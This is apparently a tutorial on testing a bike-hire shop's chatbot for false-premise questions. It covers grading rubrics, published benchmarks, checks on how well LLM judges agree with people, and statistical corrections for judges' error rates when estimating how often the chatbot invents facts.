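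"Adopts" comes first because a reply can both correct the false premise and adopt it. For example, "We don't usually hire out tandems, but it would be £40" starts like a correction but then gives a price for a bike the shop doesn't have.

### One question, five replies

A tester could replace the three labels with a simple yes or no, or with a finer scale. Suppose the yes/no question is Kumar and Chopra's, whether the reply identifies and addresses the false premise, and the shop writes its own scale from 1 to 5:

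- **1.** Gives a price or other detail as though the tandem existed.
- **2.** Gives such a detail with a hedge.
- **3.** Gives no detail and leaves the premise standing.
- **4.** Casts doubt on the premise without settling it.
- **5.** Makes clear that the shop has no tandem.

| Reply to "How much is the tandem for a day?" | Yes/no | 1 to 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tandem is £40 a day." | No | 1 | Adopts |
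| "I'm not certain, but it's probably about £40 a day." | No | 2 | Adopts |
| "I can't find that." | No | 3 | Ignores |
| "We don't hire tandems, but an e-bike is £35." | Yes | 5 | Rejects |
| "We don't hire tandems, but our cargo bike carries two and costs £45." | Yes | 5 | Rejects |

The yes/no rubric gives the first three replies the same grade, though some are worse than others. A couple told "£40 a day" may turn up expecting a tandem, while one told "I can't find that" will probably phone first. The scale captures this difference. It also places the hedged price close to the confident one, which seems right because the customer will plan around £40 either way.

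Two judges could reasonably grade "I can't find that" differently, because "that" could mean the price or the tandem. "I can't find a price for the tandem" is clearly a 3, but "I can't find a tandem on our list" deserves at least a 4 because it casts doubt on the premise.

If the shop averages scores on the scale, chatbots that behave very differently can get the same result. Suppose one chatbot answers "I can't find that" to all twenty probes, and another corrects the premise in ten and invents a price in the other ten. Both average 3, the second because (10 × 5 + 10 × 1)/20 = 3. The yes/no rubric separates them, but it gives the first chatbot 0% and the second 50%, although only the second invented anything. Counting the three labels avoids both problems because it shows that the first chatbot ignored twenty premises, while the second rejected ten and adopted ten.

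Neither rubric notices that the cargo bike doesn't exist.

### Where published tests draw the line

The judge in *PhantomBench*, the test built on invented names, decides only whether a reply abstains. Jung and Gonen count a reply as abstaining if it admits uncertainty, points out a problem with the question, asks for context, or answers a revised question instead. A reply fails if it gives information about the invented thing as though it were real, "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty".

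This is a fair standard for a model that answers from memory, which can't be sure that an unfamiliar medical term doesn't exist. It is too lenient for a chatbot with a complete price list. "I can't find that" would pass, and the hedged answer of £40 might too, if the judge considers the caveat sufficient.

Jung and Gonen also used a finer set of labels on some of the replies, which reveals another weakness. One of their types of abstention covers replies that avoid the question but still treat the thing as real. For example, "The tandem doesn't have a fixed daily price" would count as abstaining because it gives no price, but it confirms the customer's mistake.

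The strictest design comes from a test of systems that search the web in several steps, which Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *InfoDeepSeek*, introduced. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reprint its grading templates, including a separate one for questions with a false premise. The judge compares the reply with a reference answer and says yes only if the reply meets these conditions:

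- It points out or corrects the false premise.
- The premise it corrects is the one in the reference answer.
- If the reference also answers the question, the reply does too, and the answers agree.

The second condition matters for a probe such as "Does the free airport pickup run on Sundays?" when there is no free pickup. The reply "No, we're closed on Sundays" doesn't correct the false premise, because the customer still believes the pickup exists. A careless judge might accept it as a correction because it contradicts the customer. The claim about Sundays is also unsupported, since the price list doesn't give opening hours.

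The third condition suits the wrong-price probe, "At £18 a day, what do three days on the e-bike cost?" The reference would be "The e-bike is £35 a day, so three days cost £105." A chatbot that only corrects the rate leaves the customer to do the sum. The reference for the tandem question should say only that the shop has no tandem. If it also listed the e-bike as an alternative, the judge might fail a good reply for not mentioning it.

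Reference answers can also go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues reviewed apparent failures on questions about fast-changing facts and found that 76% of the errors in the reference answers arose because the facts had changed since the answers were written.

*BullshitBench v2* (petergpt, 2026), a project by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical questions built from real professional vocabulary. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade every reply green, amber or red. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, green means that the tested model identified the question as incoherent and declined to engage, amber that it flagged some issues but still engaged with the premise, and red that it answered confidently as though the question were valid. These grades are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and the final score is the mean of the three judges' grades.

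The chat version of GPT-5.5 received 34 greens, 39 ambers (the middle grade) and 27 reds. Its pass rate is 34% if only greens count as passes and 73% if ambers do too, so a yes/no version of the same test could have produced either figure.

This table applies the written instructions of the three tests to the five replies by hand.

| Reply | PhantomBench: abstains? | InfoDeepSeek: correct? | BullshitBench |
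|---|---|---|---|
| Invented price | No | No | Red |
| Hedged price | Could go either way | No | Amber or red |
| "I can't find that" | Yes | No | No clear fit |
| Correction, then e-bike | Yes | Yes | Green |
| Correction, then invented cargo bike | Yes | Yes | Green |

Ashita Orbis, in a critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*, objects that the grades don't distinguish noticing nonsense from refusing to discuss it. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply 0. Explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" appeared in 194 of 3,242 red replies, or about 6%.

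This is a reasonable objection to calling the score a "detection rate", as the project's charts do. The objection is weaker for a shop, and the critique partly concedes this by calling it valid to focus on what the user ends up believing. If a chatbot says tandems aren't on the standard list and then quotes £40, it has detected the problem, but the customer still leaves with a price for a tandem.

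The critique's figures on the judges are more useful to a team writing its own scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the middle grade to only 5% of replies, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it to 22% and GPT-5.2 to 19%. All three judges gave the same reply an amber in only 306 of 8,000 cases. A mean score of 1 can therefore come from judges who disagreed, giving a green, an amber and a red, as well as from three ambers. A label with a definite test, such as whether the reply makes clear that there is no tandem, leaves less room for such disagreement than "partial" does.

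### Does the judge agree with people?

Two judges can grade the same replies differently even when the prompt contains the correct information. Kumar and Chopra used identical prompts to have Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro label about 24,000 replies from conversations in which a user kept pressing a false premise. The judges agreed on 82% to 87% of the replies, depending on which model wrote them, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.72.

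These disagreements affected the study's results. In one experiment, Kumar and Chopra altered the internal activity of Qwen3.5 to make it more deferential, then measured the share of conversations in which it accepted the premise after first rejecting it. That share rose by 19 percentage points based on Gemini's labels and by 40 based on DeepSeek's. For three other models, Gemini's labels showed rises of 3 to 8 points, while DeepSeek's showed almost no rise.

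A tester needs human labels to decide which judge to trust, but people disagree too. The *Alternative Annotator Test* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) accounts for this by measuring whether the judge agrees with human annotators about as well as another human does.

Suppose four employees and the judge label the same replies. For each reply, the tester sets aside each employee in turn and compares that employee's label and the judge's label with the labels of the other three. If three employees and the judge label "I can't find that" as "ignores" and the fourth employee labels it "rejects", the judge does better than the fourth employee on this reply and ties with each of the others.

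Let *p* be the share of replies on which the judge matches the remaining employees at least as well as the absent one does, and *q* the share on which the absent employee does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against that employee if a statistical test shows that

p > q − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster than a person. The tester repeats this for each employee. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

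Jung and Gonen used 120 replies and four annotators, all graduate students and one of them an author of the study. Annotators had labelled 64 replies as abstentions and the other 56 as non-abstentions. With ε set at 0.15, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, won against all four. The average *p* was 0.98, so the judge did worse than the annotator it was compared with on only about 2% of the replies.

That is a strong result for the simple question of whether a reply abstains. But the test only measures the judge's agreement with its annotators, so a judge that shares their mistakes will pass even though its labels are wrong.

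A judge can also pass because the annotators disagree with each other. Jung and Gonen repeated the test with their finer labels on another 120 replies, using three annotators. The average kappa was 0.41 between annotators and 0.42 between the judge and the annotators. The judge won against two of the three annotators and passed. It was about as good as a person, but people agreed only moderately on these labels, so a shop should be cautious about any figure that depends on them.

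Passing the test on one task also doesn't show that a judge will work on another. The replies in Jung and Gonen's study were all about things that don't exist, and the judge decided only whether each reply abstained. A shop that asks whether a reply rejects, ignores or adopts a premise about its prices is asking a different question about different material, so it needs to collect its own labels. The test also doesn't give the judge's miss rate or false-alarm rate, which the shop needs to correct its count of failures.

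### When a correction contains another invention

Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies in full and checked the other statements in them against the web. Of the 64 replies, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or non-existent. So about 17% of the replies that passed the test included a fabrication, although the sample is small and the true share could be from about 10% to 28%.

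One example question was where the invented "Delta Air train crash" had happened. Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't appear to be a well-documented event of that name, and then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

Inventing the cargo bike is the same kind of error. A shop's chatbot may be especially prone to it because its instructions probably tell it to suggest an alternative when it has to say no, as a good salesperson would. The suggestion is useful if it comes from the price list, as the £35 e-bike does. But a customer who wants a bike that carries two may find an invented cargo bike even more convincing than an invented tandem, because the chatbot has just correctly said that the shop has no tandems.

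A claim check detects this. The reply makes three claims: that the shop has no tandems, that it has a cargo bike for two, and that the cargo bike costs £45. The complete price list supports the first and contradicts the others, so H = 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. However, the claim check finds no error in "I can't find that", even though that reply doesn't correct the false premise.

| Reply | Rejects the premise? | Free of unsupported claims? | Passes both? |
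|---|---|---|---|
| Invented price | No | No | No |
| Hedged price | No | No | No |
| "I can't find that" | No | Yes | No |
| Correction, then e-bike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction, then invented cargo bike | Yes | No | No |

Each check alone passes two of the five replies, but only one reply passes both. This works only if the claim extractor keeps hedged figures, because "probably about £40" is still a price the shop never set. *SealQA*, another set of questions in Hu, Singh and colleagues' study, has a grading template that handles hedges sensibly. It accepts correct answers that are hedged, but still marks a wrong statement as wrong when it follows "I think".

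The two checks work best as separate requests to the judge, because a single verdict would not show the shop which one the reply had failed, and the two failures need different fixes. A chatbot that keeps answering "I can't find that" may only need an instruction that the price list is complete, while one that invents cargo bikes needs a rule to suggest only items from the list.

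## Testing whether the chatbot denies things that are real

Suppose the hire shop's developer makes the chatbot answer every question with "I'm afraid we don't offer that." The chatbot now passes all twenty false-premise probes. But it gives the same answer to a parent who asks about child seats, which the shop does have, and the parent hires bikes somewhere else.

True-premise controls show whether a chatbot denies things that are real. "How much is the child seat for a day?" assumes something the price list confirms, so a chatbot that rejects every premise fails every control. The tester can record whether each reply accepts, ignores or denies the premise, as with the false-premise probes, except that accepting it is now correct and denying it is the error. A false denial is also a fabricated fact, but the owner is less likely to hear about it than about a promised tandem that doesn't exist,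 because a customer who is told there is no child seat just leaves without complaining.

A control question should have a premise that the chatbot can confirm from its records. If the staff lend free helmets but nobody has written this down, a chatbot asked "Where do I pick up my free helmet?" should say that it has no information. Counting that reply as a failure would encourage the developer to build a chatbot that guesses.

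The shop also needs many controls, because most customers' questions have true premises and even a low rate of denial affects many people. It needs about sixty independent controls to have a 95% chance of catching a chatbot that denies 5% of real things.

### Telling the chatbot to look for mistakes

The obvious way to fix a chatbot that accepts false premises is to instruct it to point them out. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tried this on 240 real Reddit questions from the CREPE dataset, half of which had a false premise. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B openly challenged none of the false premises. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, which had no false premise. In one case, it said that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the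 sound questions.

In Wagner's words, the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". The models were poor at telling which premises were false, so they challenged more true premises as well as more false ones. A different wording can make them accept more of both. When the prompt asked Qwen directly whether a question's premises were sound, it gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with a false premise.

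Llama did better when a separate classifier selected which questions to challenge based on the model's internal activity. With the classifier, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. A shop that rents its model from a large provider usually can't see that activity, so it has to rely on prompts and checks.

### Four question sets and many methods

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of remedies and scored each one on both kinds of question.

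| Question set | Where the questions come from | Test questions (false / true premise) |
|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Search-engine queries | 283 / 283 |
| CREPE | Reddit | 751 / 2,253 |
| Syn-QA² | Database facts with a name swapped | 300 / 300 |
| Cancer-Myth | Patient questions written by models | 100 / 100 |

A typical Syn-QA² question asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The cancer questions are subtler. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had models write patient questions that assumed them. In one, the patient's companions have said that her lymphoma is too advanced to treat, and her child asks what to expect. In fact, doctors can sometimes cure even advanced lymphoma. The researchers kept only questions whose false premise a model had failed to correct, and physicians then removed the unsound ones. Models that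 answer without correcting the premise are therefore likely to do badly on the false-premise half of this set.

Wang and colleagues' simplest method was to ask the question and let the model answer. They also tried telling the model to look for errors first, or to say yes or no to whether the question contained a false assumption before replying. In several methods, the model listed the question's presuppositions and checked each one. In others, an automatic optimiser repeatedly rewrote the prompt to raise the score, either on false-premise questions alone or on true-premise questions as well. Two further methods changed the model itself, through extra training or by switching off some internal components. The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models, with varying amounts of reference text, though some methods ran on only one or two of these models.

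Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used an existing scale for false premises and wrote a mirrored version for true premises. The summary below uses the hire shop's questions as examples.

| Score | "How much is the tandem?" (false premise) | "How much is the child seat?" (true premise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a price or ignores the mistake | Says there is no child seat |
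| 2 | May hint at the mistake but doesn't clearly correct it | Gives a partial answer, mostly doubting the question |
| 3 | Doubts the tandem or suggests checking | Neither rejects the question nor answers it |
| 4 | Corrects the mistake, with a small flaw | Answers, with a needless caveat |
| 5 | Corrects the mistake clearly and accurately | Answers without questioning the premise |

The judge passed the Alternative Annotator Test against three graduate students on both kinds of question. The students didn't label any cancer questions, which need medical expertise.

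In almost every setting, methods that did better on false premises did worse on true ones. The next table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions without any reference text. The averages come from the published distribution of scores.

| Method | False premises scoring 5 (of 100) | True premises scoring 5 (of 100) | Average, false | Average, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 29 | 100 | 2.19 | 5.00 |
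| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50 | 96 | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| Look for errors, then answer | 54 | 55 | 3.16 | 3.90 |
| List presuppositions and check each | 57 | 63 | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97 | 21 | 4.90 | 2.56 |
| Ask yes or no, then answer | 92 | 5 | 4.70 | 1.21 |

The yes-or-no method fully corrected 92 of the false premises but also rejected 94 of the true ones outright. With web search on, it rejected only one true premise but fully corrected only 28 false ones.

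The most extreme case was a Qwen model that, after extra training, corrected most of the false premises about cancer but also rejected all 100 true ones. Its training questions with false premises were about cancer, while those with true premises came from a general science set, so it may have learned to reject any question about cancer. The same could happen to a shop's chatbot if the examples in its prompt all show customers asking for things the shop doesn't have.

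The prompt tuned on both kinds of question came closest to avoiding the trade-off, raising full corrections from 29 to 50 and losing only four of the plain answers. On Syn-QA², though, the same approach raised full corrections from 76% to 94% but also raised outright rejections of true premises from 8% to 28%. Tuning with controls is clearly better than tuning without them, but the shop still has to measure the result on its own questions.

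### Rejecting what it cannot prove

A method that lists presuppositions and then checks them can fail at either step. To test the checking step alone, Wang and colleagues gave the checker 100 false and 116 true human-written presuppositions from the cancer set. Gemini 3 Flash, without retrieval or extended reasoning, correctly judged 93% of the false ones and 32.8% of the true ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

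The paper's explanation is that the checker looks for proof of a statement and answers "false" when it finds none. Consistent with this, Gemini's accuracy on the true presuppositions fell to 21.6% with reasoning switched on, and to 12.9% with reasoning and all the reference passages.

The prompt allowed the model to answer only "true" or "false". In effect, this imposed a closed-world assumption, which treats any claim missing from the documents as false, even though no set of medical documents is complete. A third option, "can't tell", might have prevented many of the false rejections, but the study didn't test one.

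The figure of 32.8% probably makes the checker look worse than it is. One of the researchers wrote out the presuppositions of the true-premise questions and counted them all as true, without a medical check. In one question, an oncologist had recommended that a patient end her pregnancy. This became the general claim that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment. The checking prompt included this claim but not the patient's story, so a careful doctor might have rejected the claim too.

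On Syn-QA², where the facts come from a database, Gemini was right about 74% of the true presuppositions and 92% of the false ones. The four small models recognised between 9% and 26% of the true ones without reference text. The bias towards denying true presuppositions is much weaker in a strong model checking plain facts.

The hire shop should be able to do even better on products and prices, because it has a complete list of them, but not on anything the list leaves out. A chatbot with a general instruction to correct false assumptions may tell customers that the shop doesn't lend helmets, so the instruction should cover only products and prices. The developer should then rerun both the controls and the probes.

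### Weighting by how common false premises are

A test with equal numbers of probes and controls gives false premises far more weight than they have in ordinary use. If *p* is the share of real questions with a false premise, and *F* and *T* are the average scores on false and true premises, the expected score is

S = pF + (1 − p)T.

Wang and colleagues used *p* = 0.13, their estimate from 100 real chat questions. Suppose one chatbot scores 2.0 on false premises and 4.8 on true ones, while a more suspicious chatbot scores 4.6 and 3.9. Their expected scores are

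0.13 × 2.0 + 0.87 × 4.8 ≈ 4.44

and

0.13 × 4.6 + 0.87 × 3.9 ≈ 3.99.

The first chatbot scores higher overall, although it handles false premises badly, because customers rarely ask questions that contain them. Wang and colleagues conclude that simply answering is the best method overall and that the yes-or-no check is the worst. For Gemini on the cancer questions without reference text, the scores work out at 4.63 for simply answering and 1.66 for the check. But the prompt tuned on both kinds of question scores 4.65, so in that setting simply answering has no advantage over a method that corrects far more mistakes.

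The weighted score has a more basic problem. A chatbot that never corrects anyone would get 1 on every false premise and 5 on every true one, for a total of 4.48, which is higher than either chatbot's score in the example. This is because a 5 on a true-premise question means only that the reply didn't challenge the premise. A chatbot that says the child seat costs £9 gets full marks. The score measures how appropriately a chatbot challenges its users, so the shop needs a separate check on whether the answers are right.

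The formula also assumes that a point lost on a false premise matters as much as a point lost on a true one. In the example, the suspicious chatbot gains 2.6 points on false premises and loses 0.9 on true ones. It comes out ahead if points on false-premise questions are worth more than

(0.87 × 0.9) / (0.13 × 2.6) ≈ 2.3

times as much. An owner could easily think so, since an invented price can lead to a wasted journey, a refund or a claim like Jake Moffatt's. But needless denials are costly too. A family that wants two city bikes and a child seat would pay £41 a day, and the shop may lose all of it by denying that it has the seat. The owner should settle on a ratio before seeing which chatbot it favours.

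The 13% figure is also weak evidence about a shop's chatbot. The questions came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a general chatbot. One researcher labelled messages ending in a question mark until there were 100, discarding those too hard to judge, often because they needed specialist knowledge. Two other annotators relabelled 50 questions each, and their labels differed from the first researcher's on 15 of the 100, more than the roughly 13 counted as having false premises.

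Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where the people asking know less. The rate for a bike shop could be higher or lower than 13%. In the example, the suspicious chatbot is the better choice if more than about 26% of questions contain false premises (0.9/3.5), so a rough count from the shop's own logs may be enough to decide.

### Charging for wrong answers

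The weighted score has no obvious way to count "I don't know", which is often the right reply. Ordinary accuracy counts it as a failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models invent facts. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Developers who choose models by such scores therefore favor ones that guess.

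In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy would place it lower, even though the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%.

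The remedy is to subtract something for each wrong answer:

Q = P(correct) − k P(wrong),

where an abstention counts as zero and *k* is the penalty. Suppose the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right about a particular question. If it answers, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p).

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is not below zero, which means

p ≥ k/(k + 1).

With *k* = 1, answering is worthwhile at 50% confidence or more. The threshold rises to 80% with *k* = 4 and 90% with *k* = 9. Ordinary accuracy is the case *k* = 0, where even a wild guess is worthwhile.

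In the hire shop example, rejecting a false premise counts as correct, while inventing a tandem price or denying that the child seat exists counts as wrong. The next table compares four imaginary chatbots on 100 questions, 13 of which have false premises.

| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy | Q for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every premise | 87 | 13 | 0 | 87% | 0.35 |
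| Rejects every premise | 13 | 87 | 0 | 13% | −3.35 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Answers carefully | 80 | 3 | 17 | 80% | 0.68 |

The chatbot that accepts everything has the highest accuracy, but the careful one beats it on the penalty score. The chatbot that accepts everything still scores better than one that never answers, because 87% of its replies are right and the threshold is 80%. It would score worse only if the penalty were above 87/13 ≈ 6.7.

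An operator can choose *k* by comparing each outcome with an abstention. If a correct answer is worth *g* more than "Please phone the shop", and a wrong answer costs *l* more, then *k* = *l*/*g*. Suppose a correct price brings in £6 more on average, because some customers never phone, and a wrong one costs £24 more in refunds and lost goodwill. Then *k* = 24/6 = 4. The owner has to guess these amounts, but has some relevant knowledge to base the guesses on.

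Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical to base penalties on real harm in general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and its users. This objection is weaker for a shop, which has only one application and knows its customers. The shop may still want different penalties for different subjects, since a wrong delivery charge is a nuisance but a wrong weight limit for the child seat could injure someone. A penalty of 99 would make answering worthwhile only at 99% confidence, so in practice the chatbot should never guess the weight limit. The shop can also set separate penalties for inventions and denials if it thinks one is worse.

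Telling the chatbot about the penalty doesn't ensure that the chatbot will act on it. In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question and tested four leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the stakes rose. But with stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. The questions were obscure, and a chatbot with a price list should have less trouble. Even so, an instruction to answer only when 80% sure requires the model to estimate its own confidence, which it may not be able to do.

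Any single value of *k* is debatable, so the shop can calculate *Q* for several. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) does this with penalties from 1 to 9 in a test of commercial assistants. In the table above, the careful chatbot scores higher than the one that accepts everything whenever *k* is greater than 0.7. An owner who thinks a wrong price does at least as much harm as a right one does good can therefore choose the careful chatbot without settling on an exact value of *k*.

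## Estimating the true rate of invention from a judge's verdicts

Suppose the owner of a hire shop runs a judge over 1,000 of its chatbot's answers, and the judge flags 308 of them, or 31%. The chatbot's true rate of invention could be 3%, with most of the flags being false alarms. A short formula corrects for the judge's errors, provided that people have labelled enough answers to measure them, which can take thousands of answers when the true rate is low.

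### From flags to fabrications

Let r be the true rate, meaning the share of answers that contain at least one fabricated fact. A judge with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f flags the fabricated answers it doesn't miss, plus some sound ones:

flagged = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f.

Suppose r is 3% and the judge is gpt-6-sol, with the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured when it checked answers against a source. Of 1,000 answers, 30 contain a fabrication, and the judge catches 28 of them. It also flags 28.8% of the 970 sound answers, or 279, so only about 9% of the answers it flags contain a fabrication.

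| If 3% of answers contain a fabrication | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, m | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| False-alarm rate, f | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Share of answers flagged | 30.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of flags that are real | 9% | 40% |

Solving the equation for r gives

r = (flagged − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.308 − 0.288)/0.653 ≈ 0.03 for gpt-6-sol and (0.052 − 0.032)/0.653 ≈ 0.03 for pplx, so it recovers the true rate of 3% from either judge's verdicts.

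*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same correction but writes it for the share of correct answers. Its "sensitivity" is the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, which is 1 − f here, and its "specificity" is the chance that the judge rejects an incorrect one, which is 1 − m. Anyone copying the formula has to check whether it is written for correct or incorrect answers, because swapping m and f makes the correction for gpt-6-sol give 38% instead of 3%.

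The uncorrected share is too high when r is below f/(m + f) and too low when r is above it. This threshold is 83% for gpt-6-sol, so its uncorrected share will be too high for almost any chatbot. For pplx the threshold is about 9%, so its share is too high for chatbots that rarely invent facts and too low for those that do so more often.

The denominator, 1 − m − f, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The first equation can also be written as

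flagged = f + rJ,

which shows how weak the signal is. Both judges have a J of 0.653. If the developer cuts the invention rate from 3% to 1%, the share that gpt-6-sol flags falls only from 30.8% to 29.5%, and an owner watching that figure would probably see no improvement.

### How much the labels leave uncertain

The shop has to estimate m and f from a *calibration set*, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Liu and colleagues' figures come from other chatbots and other documents, so they are a reason to try a judge but not a substitute for measuring it. The corrected rate then has three sources of error: the flagged share, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues' approximate 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

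1.96 √[ F(1 − F)/N + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/S + r² m(1 − m)/X ] / J,

where F is the flagged share among N judged answers, S is the number of sound answers that people have labelled, and X is the number of fabricated ones.

The table works this out for a true rate of 3%. The contributions combine as squares, so the total is less than their sum.

| Source of uncertainty | gpt-6-sol | pplx |
|---|---|---|
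| False-alarm rate, from 200 sound answers | ±9.3 points | ±3.6 points |
| Flagged share, from 1,000 judged answers | ±4.4 | ±2.1 |
| Miss rate, from 50 fabricated answers | ±0.3 | ±0.6 |
| All three | ±10.3 | ±4.2 |

With either judge, the interval around 3% includes zero, so the owner can't tell whether the chatbot invents things occasionally or never. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the uncertainty in the second row, so even a million verdicts would leave gpt-6-sol's estimate uncertain by more than nine percentage points.

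An error in the false-alarm rate f affects the estimate more than an equal error in m, because f applies to the 97% of answers that are sound and m applies only to the other 3%.

Lee and colleagues make two adjustments for small samples. They add two imaginary verdicts, one right and one wrong, to each group of labels, because a judge with no false alarms on 200 sound answers would otherwise seem certain never to raise one. They also limit the interval to 0–100%. The correction can produce impossible values, such as (0.028 − 0.032)/0.653 ≈ −0.6% if pplx flags 28 answers in 1,000. A negative estimate means only that the judge raised fewer false alarms than expected, and the upper end of the interval is still worth reporting.

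In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

### Which answers to label

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, to get a rough idea of the judge's errors, and then dividing the remaining budget so that

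X/S ≈ [F/(1 − F)] × √(m/f).

This rule gives a labelled sample with roughly one fabricated answer for every six sound ones when pplx is the judge, and one for every five with gpt-6-sol. But the rule assumes that the judge rarely errs, so that the share it flags is close to the true rate, and neither judge is that accurate. Minimising the variance formula directly, for a true rate of 3%, gives one fabricated answer for every 12 sound ones with pplx and one for every 62 with gpt-6-sol. A plain random sample contains one for every 32. A shop with a fairly good chatbot therefore gains little from searching for fabrications to label, beyond the few it needs to estimate m at all.

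The Rogan-Gladen correction works even if the calibration set has a different share of fabrications from ordinary conversations, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The shop could therefore add failed false-premise probes to its labelled fabrications, but the error rates could easily differ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers to estimate how many were similar. In a calibration set built around AI reviewers, the judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The researchers also applied those error rates to pairs of human reviewers, but acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether the rates carried over.

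An error in the assumed miss rate changes the hire shop's estimate only modestly. Fabrications in real conversations may be subtler than those that probes provoke, and pplx caught only 57% of answers with a single unsupported passage. If its true miss rate is 43% and the shop assumes 31.5%, a true invention rate of 3% would be estimated as 2.5%. An error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate much more. If the judge flags 5.2% of sound answers in real conversations and the shop assumes 3.2%, a true invention rate of 3% would be estimated as 6%. The sound answers in the calibration set should therefore be chosen at random from real conversations.

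If human reviewers wrongly label 1% of sound answers as fabricated, they add about one percentage point to a true rate of 3%, and no correction based on their labels will remove that error. A second reviewer should read every answer that the first calls fabricated, and neither should see the judge's verdict beforehand.

The shop also needs a separate set of answers for adjusting the judge's prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares rewording a prompt after looking at its errors on the calibration set to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. After such rewording, the judge will do better on the calibration set than on new answers, so the correction will be too small.

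### When people should do it alone

If the staff will label 250 answers anyway, they could pick them at random and report the share that contain a fabrication. At a true rate of 3%, the margin of error is about ±2.1 points, which is smaller than for either judge in the table above.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge helps. Suppose the calibration set is a large random sample and the judge can grade unlimited answers for free. The corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only if

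r(1 − r)J² > r m(1 − m) + (1 − r) f(1 − f).

At a true rate of 3%, the left side is 0.012 for both judges. The right side is 0.037 for pplx and 0.20 for gpt-6-sol, so both fall well short. The correction with pplx would beat using people alone only if the chatbot invented something in 20% to 37% of its answers, and with gpt-6-sol it never would. Even a judge that caught every invention would need a false-alarm rate below about 2.9% to be useful at a true rate of 3%. As a rule of thumb, the false-alarm rate has to be lower than the rate the shop wants to measure.

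Lee and colleagues tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. Checking a claim against a price list is probably easier still, but the chatbot's low error rate makes the condition harder to meet.

An owner may need only evidence that the rate is below some limit, rather than the exact rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The test works out what share of answers the judge would flag if the chatbot were at the limit, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the limit is 5%, the judge has graded 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 200 sound answers and 50 fabricated ones. To keep the risk of wrongly passing a bad chatbot at about 5%, the test passes a chatbot judged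 by pplx only if fewer than 4.4% of its answers are flagged. A chatbot is more likely than not to pass only if its true rate is below about 1.8%. With gpt-6-sol as the judge, the flagged share must be below 27.0%, but that judge flags 28.8% of sound answers, so a chatbot that never invented anything would usually fail. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may become inaccurate when failures are rare, as they usually are with a good chatbot.

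### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same labels more efficiently. It measures how far the judge's total is from the human total in a random sample and subtracts the difference, instead of estimating m and f separately.

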